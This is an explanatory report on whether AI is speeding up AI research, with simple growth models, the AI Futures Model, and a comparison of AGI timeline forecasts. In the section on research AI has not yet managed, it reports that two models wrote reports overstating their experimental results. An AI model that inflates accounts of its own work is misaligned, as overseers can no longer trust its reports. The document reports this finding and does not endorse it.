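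One result supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI researchers can manage without human-like learning. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours of chip time in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Newer models can evidently keep learning from their own experiments for days within a single project, even though their weights are frozen. TasteVal doesn't test whether they would choose better experiments on the next project.

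It also does not test the choice of problem. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer by giving six leading models seven recent papers on language processing. The models proposed and ranked 415 small follow-up experiments, and a separate agent tried to run them all. A panel of three AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the experiment each model had written down first.

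### Research that AI has not yet managed

Two other tests required more than good experiments on a defined problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent one.

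In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases.

These failures are directly relevant to the learning gap, because a method that lets models learn on the job would be a new training method, and probably harder to find than Epoch AI's. But the failures are few and somewhat dated. Neither study gave the newest models a fair attempt at an unfamiliar problem, and a company searching for a better way for models to learn would make far more than a few attempts.

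Google DeepMind has described its own progress in two different ways. In October, it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November.

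Recursive self-improvement usually means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely for AI's help with research, which would be consistent with the October report. Or things may have changed within weeks, as Google released several new models. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it included measurements. It suggests that heavy use of AI does not automatically double a company's progress. A company that writes most of its code with AI may still have to wait for people to decide what the code should do.

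### How much extra labour a speed-up requires

Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the work that researchers get done. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

progress = k × √(labour × experiments)

Here k is a constant. If the computing power stays the same, progress goes with the square root of labour. An early estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which Zvi cites, was about 1.7. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, the company would need:

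√(new labour / old labour) = 1.7, so new labour / old labour = 1.7² ≈ 2.9

AI would have to let each researcher do almost three days' work in one day. METR's later estimate of 1.9 requires 3.6 times the labour.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the true requirement is higher. Companies also improve models by training them with more computing power each year, and AI's help with research does not speed up that part. To double the overall rate of progress, software must advance three times as fast if it normally provides half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it provides two-thirds. Cotra allows for software advancing two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour.

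Discoveries also use up the easiest ideas, so sustaining a faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as productive, which is close to the twelvefold gain they report. The match is encouraging but weak, because both numbers are very rough.

Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be six times as fast, which takes 36 times the labour under the square-root rule. If training compute normally supplied half of progress and kept growing only at its usual pace, software would have to advance 11 times as fast, which takes 121 times the labour. A company couldn't hire that many good researchers, but it could run that many copies of a model, which would be enough if the copies could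 do the whole job.

### When faster research would keep getting faster

A one-off doubling of research speed is different from an acceleration that feeds itself. Economists describe the difference with a simple model of growth. Let S be the level of software, meaning how efficiently a company's methods turn computing power into capability, and let R be research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard formula, which in this notation becomes:

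growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant and λ measures the return to effort. Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, so doubling the software level divides the growth rate by 2^β.

When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy chips. When AI does it, better software also means better researchers. If research effort grows in proportion to S, the formula becomes:

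growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, software that has become ten times as efficient improves 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as fast as at the start. If the values are swapped, it improves only about 0.6 times as fast, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

Nobody has measured λ and β separately for AI research with much confidence, but their ratio is easier to estimate. During a period of steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available numbers. Leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Taking 2.5-fold growth for staff, and treating all other costs as chips, research effort grew about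 threefold a year. Estimates of software progress range from 1.5 to ten times a year, but the lowest is for small models, and the same study gives 2.5 times for the largest. Using 2.5 and ten, the ratio in logarithms is between:

ln 2.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.8 and ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

These numbers mean progress could be anywhere from slightly below the threshold to well above it. But the calculation counts chips as part of research effort, and better software does not produce more chips. If S raises only the labour half of research effort, effort grows with √S and the ratio must exceed 2, and only the highest estimate does.

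A more detailed calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also puts current progress below the threshold. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Gains reported by AI engineers suggest the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, although it seems to be rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

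Their estimate leaves out research taste. Choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding computing power, because a company learns as much from fewer runs. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measurements of taste to the calculation and found that progress could then sustain itself over most of the plausible range. This requires a fully automated company in which AI directs every experiment. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call these results naive extrapolations, since the calculation assumes that taste in large company projects improves as quickly as it does on their one-chip problems.

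Full automation may not be close. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. Agents that often fail can still help researchers a lot, because the researchers notice the failures and try again. A company without human researchers would need other agents to do that.

However, closing the learning gap doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. If research merely stayed twice as fast for several years, developers would still solve the problem much sooner.

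### Whether experiments would hold research back

Computing power is the most obvious limit on automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment and the chips are already busy, a million AI researchers would mostly add to the experiments waiting to run.

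How serious this is depends on whether research labour can substitute for experiments. The square-root rule assumes it partly can, since more careful thought may show that an experiment is unnecessary. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this substitution from companies' spending was inconclusive.

TasteVal provides some evidence that thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This reduced the chip time it needed to reach the same result by a factor of 1.38, but cost 53% more. The confidence interval for that factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect. In a separate exercise, models predicted the results of experiments before anyone ran them. The best have closed about half the gap between a simple guess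 and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

Research on online learning might need fewer chips than research on pretraining, because several proposed methods, such as sparse updates, first showed results on models with around a billion weights. But methods that reduce forgetting in small models often work less well in other settings, and researchers must eventually test a promising one on a leading model over a long period. Those tests would be few and large, and extra AI researchers would do little to shorten them.

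Progress could also stall if AI improves some parts of training but not others. Suppose two necessary steps each take half the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total computation falls to 50.5% of the original, so the overall gain is slightly less than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also starts to improve the other step.

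### Goals that are hard to measure

Cindy Wu raises a different objection in a comment that Patel answers. Wu argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measurements that a model cannot cheat. If Wu is right, AI that is good only at raising scores will improve rapidly at tasks people know how to score, but will improve little at other tasks.

Patel replies that AI research already has good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text outside its training data, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one measure often help with others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also worked for general text and images. They first developed reasoning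 models on mathematics and simple programming, and these too became useful in many fields.

Wu considers training data the hard part, and Patel addresses it with a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with the architectures of the same years, and found that better data explained more of the progress. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and generation of artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects, so automated researchers might be able to do it too.

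These answers are good for general ability but less convincing for learning on the job. The strongest models already score close to 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, yet no one has shown them steadily getting better at a job. Developers who use short games to measure learning may end up with models that master the games but still can't learn on the job. The pretraining data study also does not cover the rare and delayed signals from which an employee learns.

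A company could build a closer measure from records of real work. The insurance firm might have an archive of six months' claims, with the outcome of each appeal. At 300 claims a month and ten minutes each, an assistant could work through all 1,800 in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. The company could test hundreds of learning methods side by side and compare each assistant's last hundred decisions with those of a fresh copy. AI researchers could then try to increase that difference, just as they try to lower an error rate.

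But an assistant tested on an archive cannot get answers to its questions or see what would have happened if it had asked for another document. A method could also do well on old claims by fitting that firm's habits, then fail at the next firm. The measure is therefore imperfect, as Wu would expect, but a search that uses it can still find good methods if people check the highest-scoring ones in real jobs. Each check might take months.

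Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Research could speed up sharply while broad capabilities improved no faster than before. Patel expects broad capabilities to improve faster too. He points out that GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and thinks as much progress again would produce models as generally capable as people. Past progress supports his view that capabilities would improve broadly, but it doesn't show that learning over months would improve at the same rate, since the agent tests of 2026 found that stronger models did not always learn more from experience.

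### How much sooner learning might improve

Suppose Patel's 2025 forecast was right for research at its old pace, so that human-level learning on the job would still be six years away at the end of 2026. The next table divides those six years by different speed-ups to show roughly how much the remaining time depends on them.

| Speed of research compared with the old pace | Time needed | Human-level learning arrives |
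|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 6 years | End of 2032 |
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 4.6 years | Mid-2031 |
| 2 times (METR's estimate) | 3 years | End of 2029 |
| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| 6 times (Patel's expectation) | 1 year | End of 2027 |

Research on learning would therefore have to run about three times as fast as before, starting now, to meet Kokotajlo's date of 2028. METR's central estimate points to the end of 2029. These dates assume that the whole field speeds up as much as Anthropic has, and that learning research speeds up as much as work on well-specified tasks.

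If half of the six years went to work that AI could not speed up, such as long trials in real workplaces, doubling the speed of the rest would mean that human-level learning arrived in mid-2031. Even if the rest took no time at all, it would not arrive before the end of 2029. But the research speedup at Anthropic may still be increasing, and Patel's six years were a guess about a problem that someone might solve with a single good idea.

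## What probabilities do forecasters give to AGI within a few years?

Published estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 range from less than 0.1% to more than 50%. The highest come from people who study how AI might automate AI research, and several of them raised their estimates sharply in November 2026. Broad surveys of experts imply a chance closer to 10%. Part of the gap comes from real disagreement, but the forecasters also considered different events, made their estimates in different years and assumed different things about whether companies will slow down on purpose.

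### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project has published one of the most detailed forecasts. Its model simulates progress at a leading AI company many times, each time with different plausible values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The forecast probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of simulations that reach it by then.

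The model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that trains an AI with four times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient has 12 times the effective compute. As effective compute grows, the simulated AI improves in coding ability and research taste.

In the model, AI first takes over coding, until it becomes an Automated Coder (AC). Faster coding lets the company try more ideas, but its experiments still have to share a limited supply of chips. AI then gets better at choosing experiments, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, assumes that the best human researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

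From then on, each improvement in AI helps build better AI, but new ideas also get harder to find. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's December 2025 settings, better research taste was enough on its own to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before.

The model estimates the date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone closest to AGI, using a very rough conversion from AI research ability to general ability. This conversion is the model's crudest step, and it does not represent learning a job over several months.

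### Estimating when AI could take over coding

The original model dated the AC by extending METR's time horizons, usually on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, Kokotajlo defended this with a simple picture. Suppose an AI's score on a project after t hours is a₀ + at and a person's is h₀ + ht. The AI starts ahead but improves more slowly, so the person catches up after:

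time horizon = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

If the AI starts 10 points ahead and gains 0.5 points an hour while the person gains 1, the person catches up after 20 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, its horizon is 100 hours, and if it gains 1, the person never catches up. The same increase in the AI's rate of improvement therefore lengthens the horizon more as that rate approaches the person's. The rate depends partly on how well the AI learns during a project, so weak learning could keep the horizon finite.

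A reader objected that an AI doesn't need an infinite time horizon to replace programmers, since a 40-year career might contain only ten years of actual programming. Kokotajlo agreed that an ordinary exponential trend with a lower horizon requirement for the automated coder was reasonable, and the model allows for that.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to date the AC. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

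months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its method biased the result downwards. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in an April survey. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would delay the AC to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would bring it forward to September 2027.

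All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident, but he had chosen the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his values.

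### Forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

The forecasters adjust the model's output for things it leaves out, such as training data shortages and errors in the model. The table shows their adjusted medians for the AC.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

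Their dates for AGI, which they define as TED-AI, were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (Lifland, 2026) gave medians of December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. In April the AI Futures Project moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. Time horizons had grown faster than expected, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

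Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for the AC were about two years apart, but they differed far more about how late it might arrive. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave 60% by January 2030, having lowered the model's figure of 70% to allow for problems nobody had thought of.

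Some of the shift in the forecasts since December may come from a change in the question. In August the group specified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, it had not said clearly whether the forecasts allowed for government action, and some members had assumed there would be none.

### The November update

In November, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed the group's forecasts more than anything else had that year. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI assistance was now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

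Everyone in the group now expects a SAR in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

They tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extrapolating Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI can do gives late 2027, and using the productivity gains its staff report gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations accounts for automation speeding up progress further.

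They also looked at only the simulations in which AI's help had reached 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those simulations was February 2027. The dates became later when they also required 1.2-fold in May, because that implied slower growth between May and November.

This filtering has a serious weakness, because a model that matches what happened in fewer than 4% of its simulations may be wrong, and those few simulations may be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues say the model was wrong, but they could not reach a firm conclusion about why. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

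The forecast also depends heavily on one company and one uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that too, its contribution would be about 1.24, barely above May's figure of 1.2, which would remove most of the reason for the update. A true speed-up of 3 would be an even larger surprise in the other direction.

### Christiano, Zvi, Erdil and Alexander

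Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, by which he means AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow down. If the same chance applied in each later year, the total would reach about 70% after three years, but the yearly chance may well fall if automated research disappoints.

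He was much more cautious in Patel's earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, where he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though he has low confidence in the data. He cited a benchmark of freelance projects, apparently the Remote Labor Index, on which AI had gone from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

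October's results in mathematics also alarmed him. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks mathematics advanced more that month than in the previous decade, and that machine learning could speed up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

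Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks they are too large. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also asks why those people needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

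Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. When Patel brought him together with Kokotajlo in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving its own software very quickly with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak to consider it likely.

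In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, Kokotajlo guessed that developers would mostly solve continual learning by January 2029 or 2030, shortly before AGI. His own dates for AGI were later at that time.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

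The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects AGI later than Kokotajlo does. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for the later dates include that AI may need continual learning that notes cannot replace, and a shortage of computing power from about 2028.

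### Company leaders, forecasting sites and markets

Leaders of AI companies often give early dates without probabilities. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that AI might be six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). His company, Anthropic, had officially predicted "powerful AI", roughly equal to Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

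TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) lists several other predictions. In February, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that AI would match people at most professional work in 12 to 18 months. Elon Musk predicted AGI by the end of 2026. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance by 2030, and Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, thought AGI was ten years away.

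OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but said the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). A goal like this is weak evidence of how likely the company is to succeed.

Forecasting websites combine the estimates of many people. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 users of Metaculus gave a median of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI" system, with a 25% chance by 26 March 2028. To estimate the chance by the end of 2028, one can draw a straight line between those two points, which are 957 days apart. The end of 2028 comes 280 days after the first:

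25% + 25% × 280/957 ≈ 32%

The same calculation gives 42% by the end of 2029. The question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), defines AGI differently from usual. The system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges, assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. This requires some robotics but not the ability to do every office job.

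In less than a year, the median moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 in the October 2025 forecast. The date by which the chance reaches 25% moved less than seven months earlier, from October 2028 to March 2028, so the implied chance by the end of 2028 rose only from about 26% to 32%.

The site's forecasts for different questions do not fit together well. Its users expected a weaker form of general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later, in January 2030. That is ten months before their median date for general AI. Far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, so the mismatch may only mean that different groups answered each question.

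On prediction markets, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. TechBullion reports that traders on Kalshi gave a 40% chance in January 2026 that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, while traders on Polymarket gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. Both figures predate the year's largest advances. The price in a market about one company also depends on who decides whether the company has succeeded, and traders have little reason to tie up money for years to correct a price.

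### Expert surveys and the case against early AGI

Surveys of broader groups give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs.

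The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on the milestone. Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the chance by a given year or the year when the chance would reach a given level. Such large differences suggest that many respondents had no settled view.

A few writers consider early AGI almost impossible. The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from late 2025, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 forum exchange, cites an article in which Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis conclude that using METR's graph to predict the abilities of future AI "is misguided".

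Distrusting one graph is a reason to be less confident in early dates, but not to be nearly certain that they're wrong. Suppose a sceptic allows a 2% chance that the AI Futures Project understands the situation correctly and that AGI therefore has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. That alone adds 1 percentage point to the sceptic's estimate, ten times the essay's limit of 1 in 1,000. To stay below that limit, the sceptic would have to give the group's view less than a 0.2% chance of being right.

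### What a median date leaves out

A median of 2050 sounds like a prediction that nothing will happen by 2029. But it only means that half the probability falls before 2050, and some of that half may fall in the next three years. If the chance is the same every year, the chance within n years, given a median m years away, is:

P(n) = 1 − 0.5^(n/m)

From 2026, a median of 2050 is 24 years away, so the chance within three years is 1 − 0.5^(3/24), or about 8%. The Institute's median is also conditional on the milestone coming this century, so for an expert who gave that only an 80% chance, the three-year chance would be closer to 7%.

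Forecasts with the same median can give very different probabilities of AGI within a few years. A forecaster whose estimate is a bell curve centered on 2050, with a standard deviation of eight years, gives about a 0.4% chance of AGI within three years. Another forecaster with a median of 2050 might give a 25% chance that automated research produces AGI by 2029 and, if it fails, expect slow progress with just under a 2% chance of AGI each year after that.

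Erdil's forecast is an example of the second pattern. His median is 2040, which would imply only about a 10% chance before 2029 if the chance were the same each year, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass any human expert by then. The comparison isn't exact, because his 2040 date is for full automation. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey likewise gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, though their median was 2047.

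The most likely year can also differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. *AI 2027* described a course of events its authors thought especially likely, but when it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* notes that several newspapers later compared the scenario's dates with the authors' new medians, which made their forecasts seem to have changed more than they had.

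### The forecasts compared

In the next table, ≈ marks calculated figures. Most come from drawing a straight line between two probabilities the forecasters gave, but those for the Forecasting Research Institute assume a constant yearly chance.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR, without a deliberate slowdown | Over 50% | Over 50% |
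| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI, without a deliberate slowdown | At least 35–65% | At least 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | AI beyond any human expert | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | AI beyond any human expert | About 20% | Not given |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | At least 33% | At least 33% |
| Zvi | Nov 2026 | Something close to a SAR, without a slowdown | Probable, no figure | Probable, no figure |
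| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | "General AI", including some robotics | ≈32% | ≈42% |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | ≈29% | ≈32% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | ≈6% | ≈8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | The same | ≈6% | ≈9% |
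| Kalshi traders | Jan 2026 | AGI at OpenAI | Not given | At most 40% |
| Khoja | 2025 | Over 95 points on *A Definition of AGI* | 50% | ≈65% |
| *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* | Late 2025 | AGI | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | ≈12% | ≈14% |

### Definitions, evidence and slowdowns

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. A SAR only has to be excellent at AI research, so it might learn poorly on the job and still count. Someone who expects a SAR in 2027 can therefore give AGI a lower probability without contradiction, and the AI Futures Project's figures for TED-AI are consistent with that view. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had to imagine AI that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, so falling short in even one would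 delay the date.

Forecasts of when AGI will first exist also differ from forecasts of its effect on jobs. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work within three years of being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and a 50% chance within ten years. Headlines sometimes confuse AGI with its dangers too. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, rather than of AGI, at 4% within a year and 15% within three.

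Forecasters such as Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree even when they have the same milestone in mind. The evidence varies greatly with the tasks examined. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, they were only a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on the ordinary ones.

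People who think AI research consists mostly of easily checked tasks will therefore expect automation soon, while those who think it resembles the ordinary tasks, or who care about jobs such as the claims handler's, will expect it later. The age of a forecast also matters, because only those from the last two months could take into account METR's assessment and October's mathematical results.

A deliberate slowdown could delay AGI even if the technical forecasts are right. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if companies go as fast as they can, but only 10% if they or governments slow development substantially. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is:

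0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

The AI Futures Project and Christiano give the first kind of number, and both want companies to slow down. Metaculus users and market traders forecast what will actually happen, so their figures may be lower partly because they expect delays.

### Who may be biased, and in which direction

Company leaders have reasons to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because the prospect attracts investors, customers and staff. But predicting an early date can also hurt a company, since announcing superintelligence for next year invites regulation. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal results, so their forecasts may reflect information that outsiders lack. Erdil, who thinks it is too early to pause, works for a company that a pause would affect.

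People who work on AI safety may lean towards early dates too. Those who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose the field, and in 2021 Lifland discounted their forecasts for this reason. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that urgency also helps safety organisations raise money, but considered it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself, and his call for a pause goes against OpenAI's commercial interest.

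Surveys of experts may lean the other way. Many respondents have spent little time on the question, and people naturally assume that the next few years will resemble the last few. That assumption is usually good, which may be why superforecasters also give late dates, but it works badly when a trend is speeding up. Both sceptics who have publicly called early AGI impossible and forecasters known for a scenario set in 2027 have reputations to protect.

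The early forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. Lifland recalls that in 2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for coding uplift partly because he respected Lifland's and Ryan Greenblatt's opinions. In November, the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Patel all moved to earlier dates within about a week, after the same METR report and month of mathematical results. If METR overestimated AI's contribution at Anthropic, several of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

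## How accurate have earlier forecasts of fast AI progress been?

Over the past two years, most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming tests and how much money it would earn. But predictions that AI would match people at all work by a certain date have been wrong each time the date arrived. People who expect AGI by 2029 have a fairly good forecasting record, but mostly for test scores and revenue.

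### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. A good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

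Several of these forecasts come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make new forecasts every month. Todd predicted that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

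Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about ten hours, as its 50% horizon of a work week suggests, his forecast was also slightly low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may turn out to be too high.

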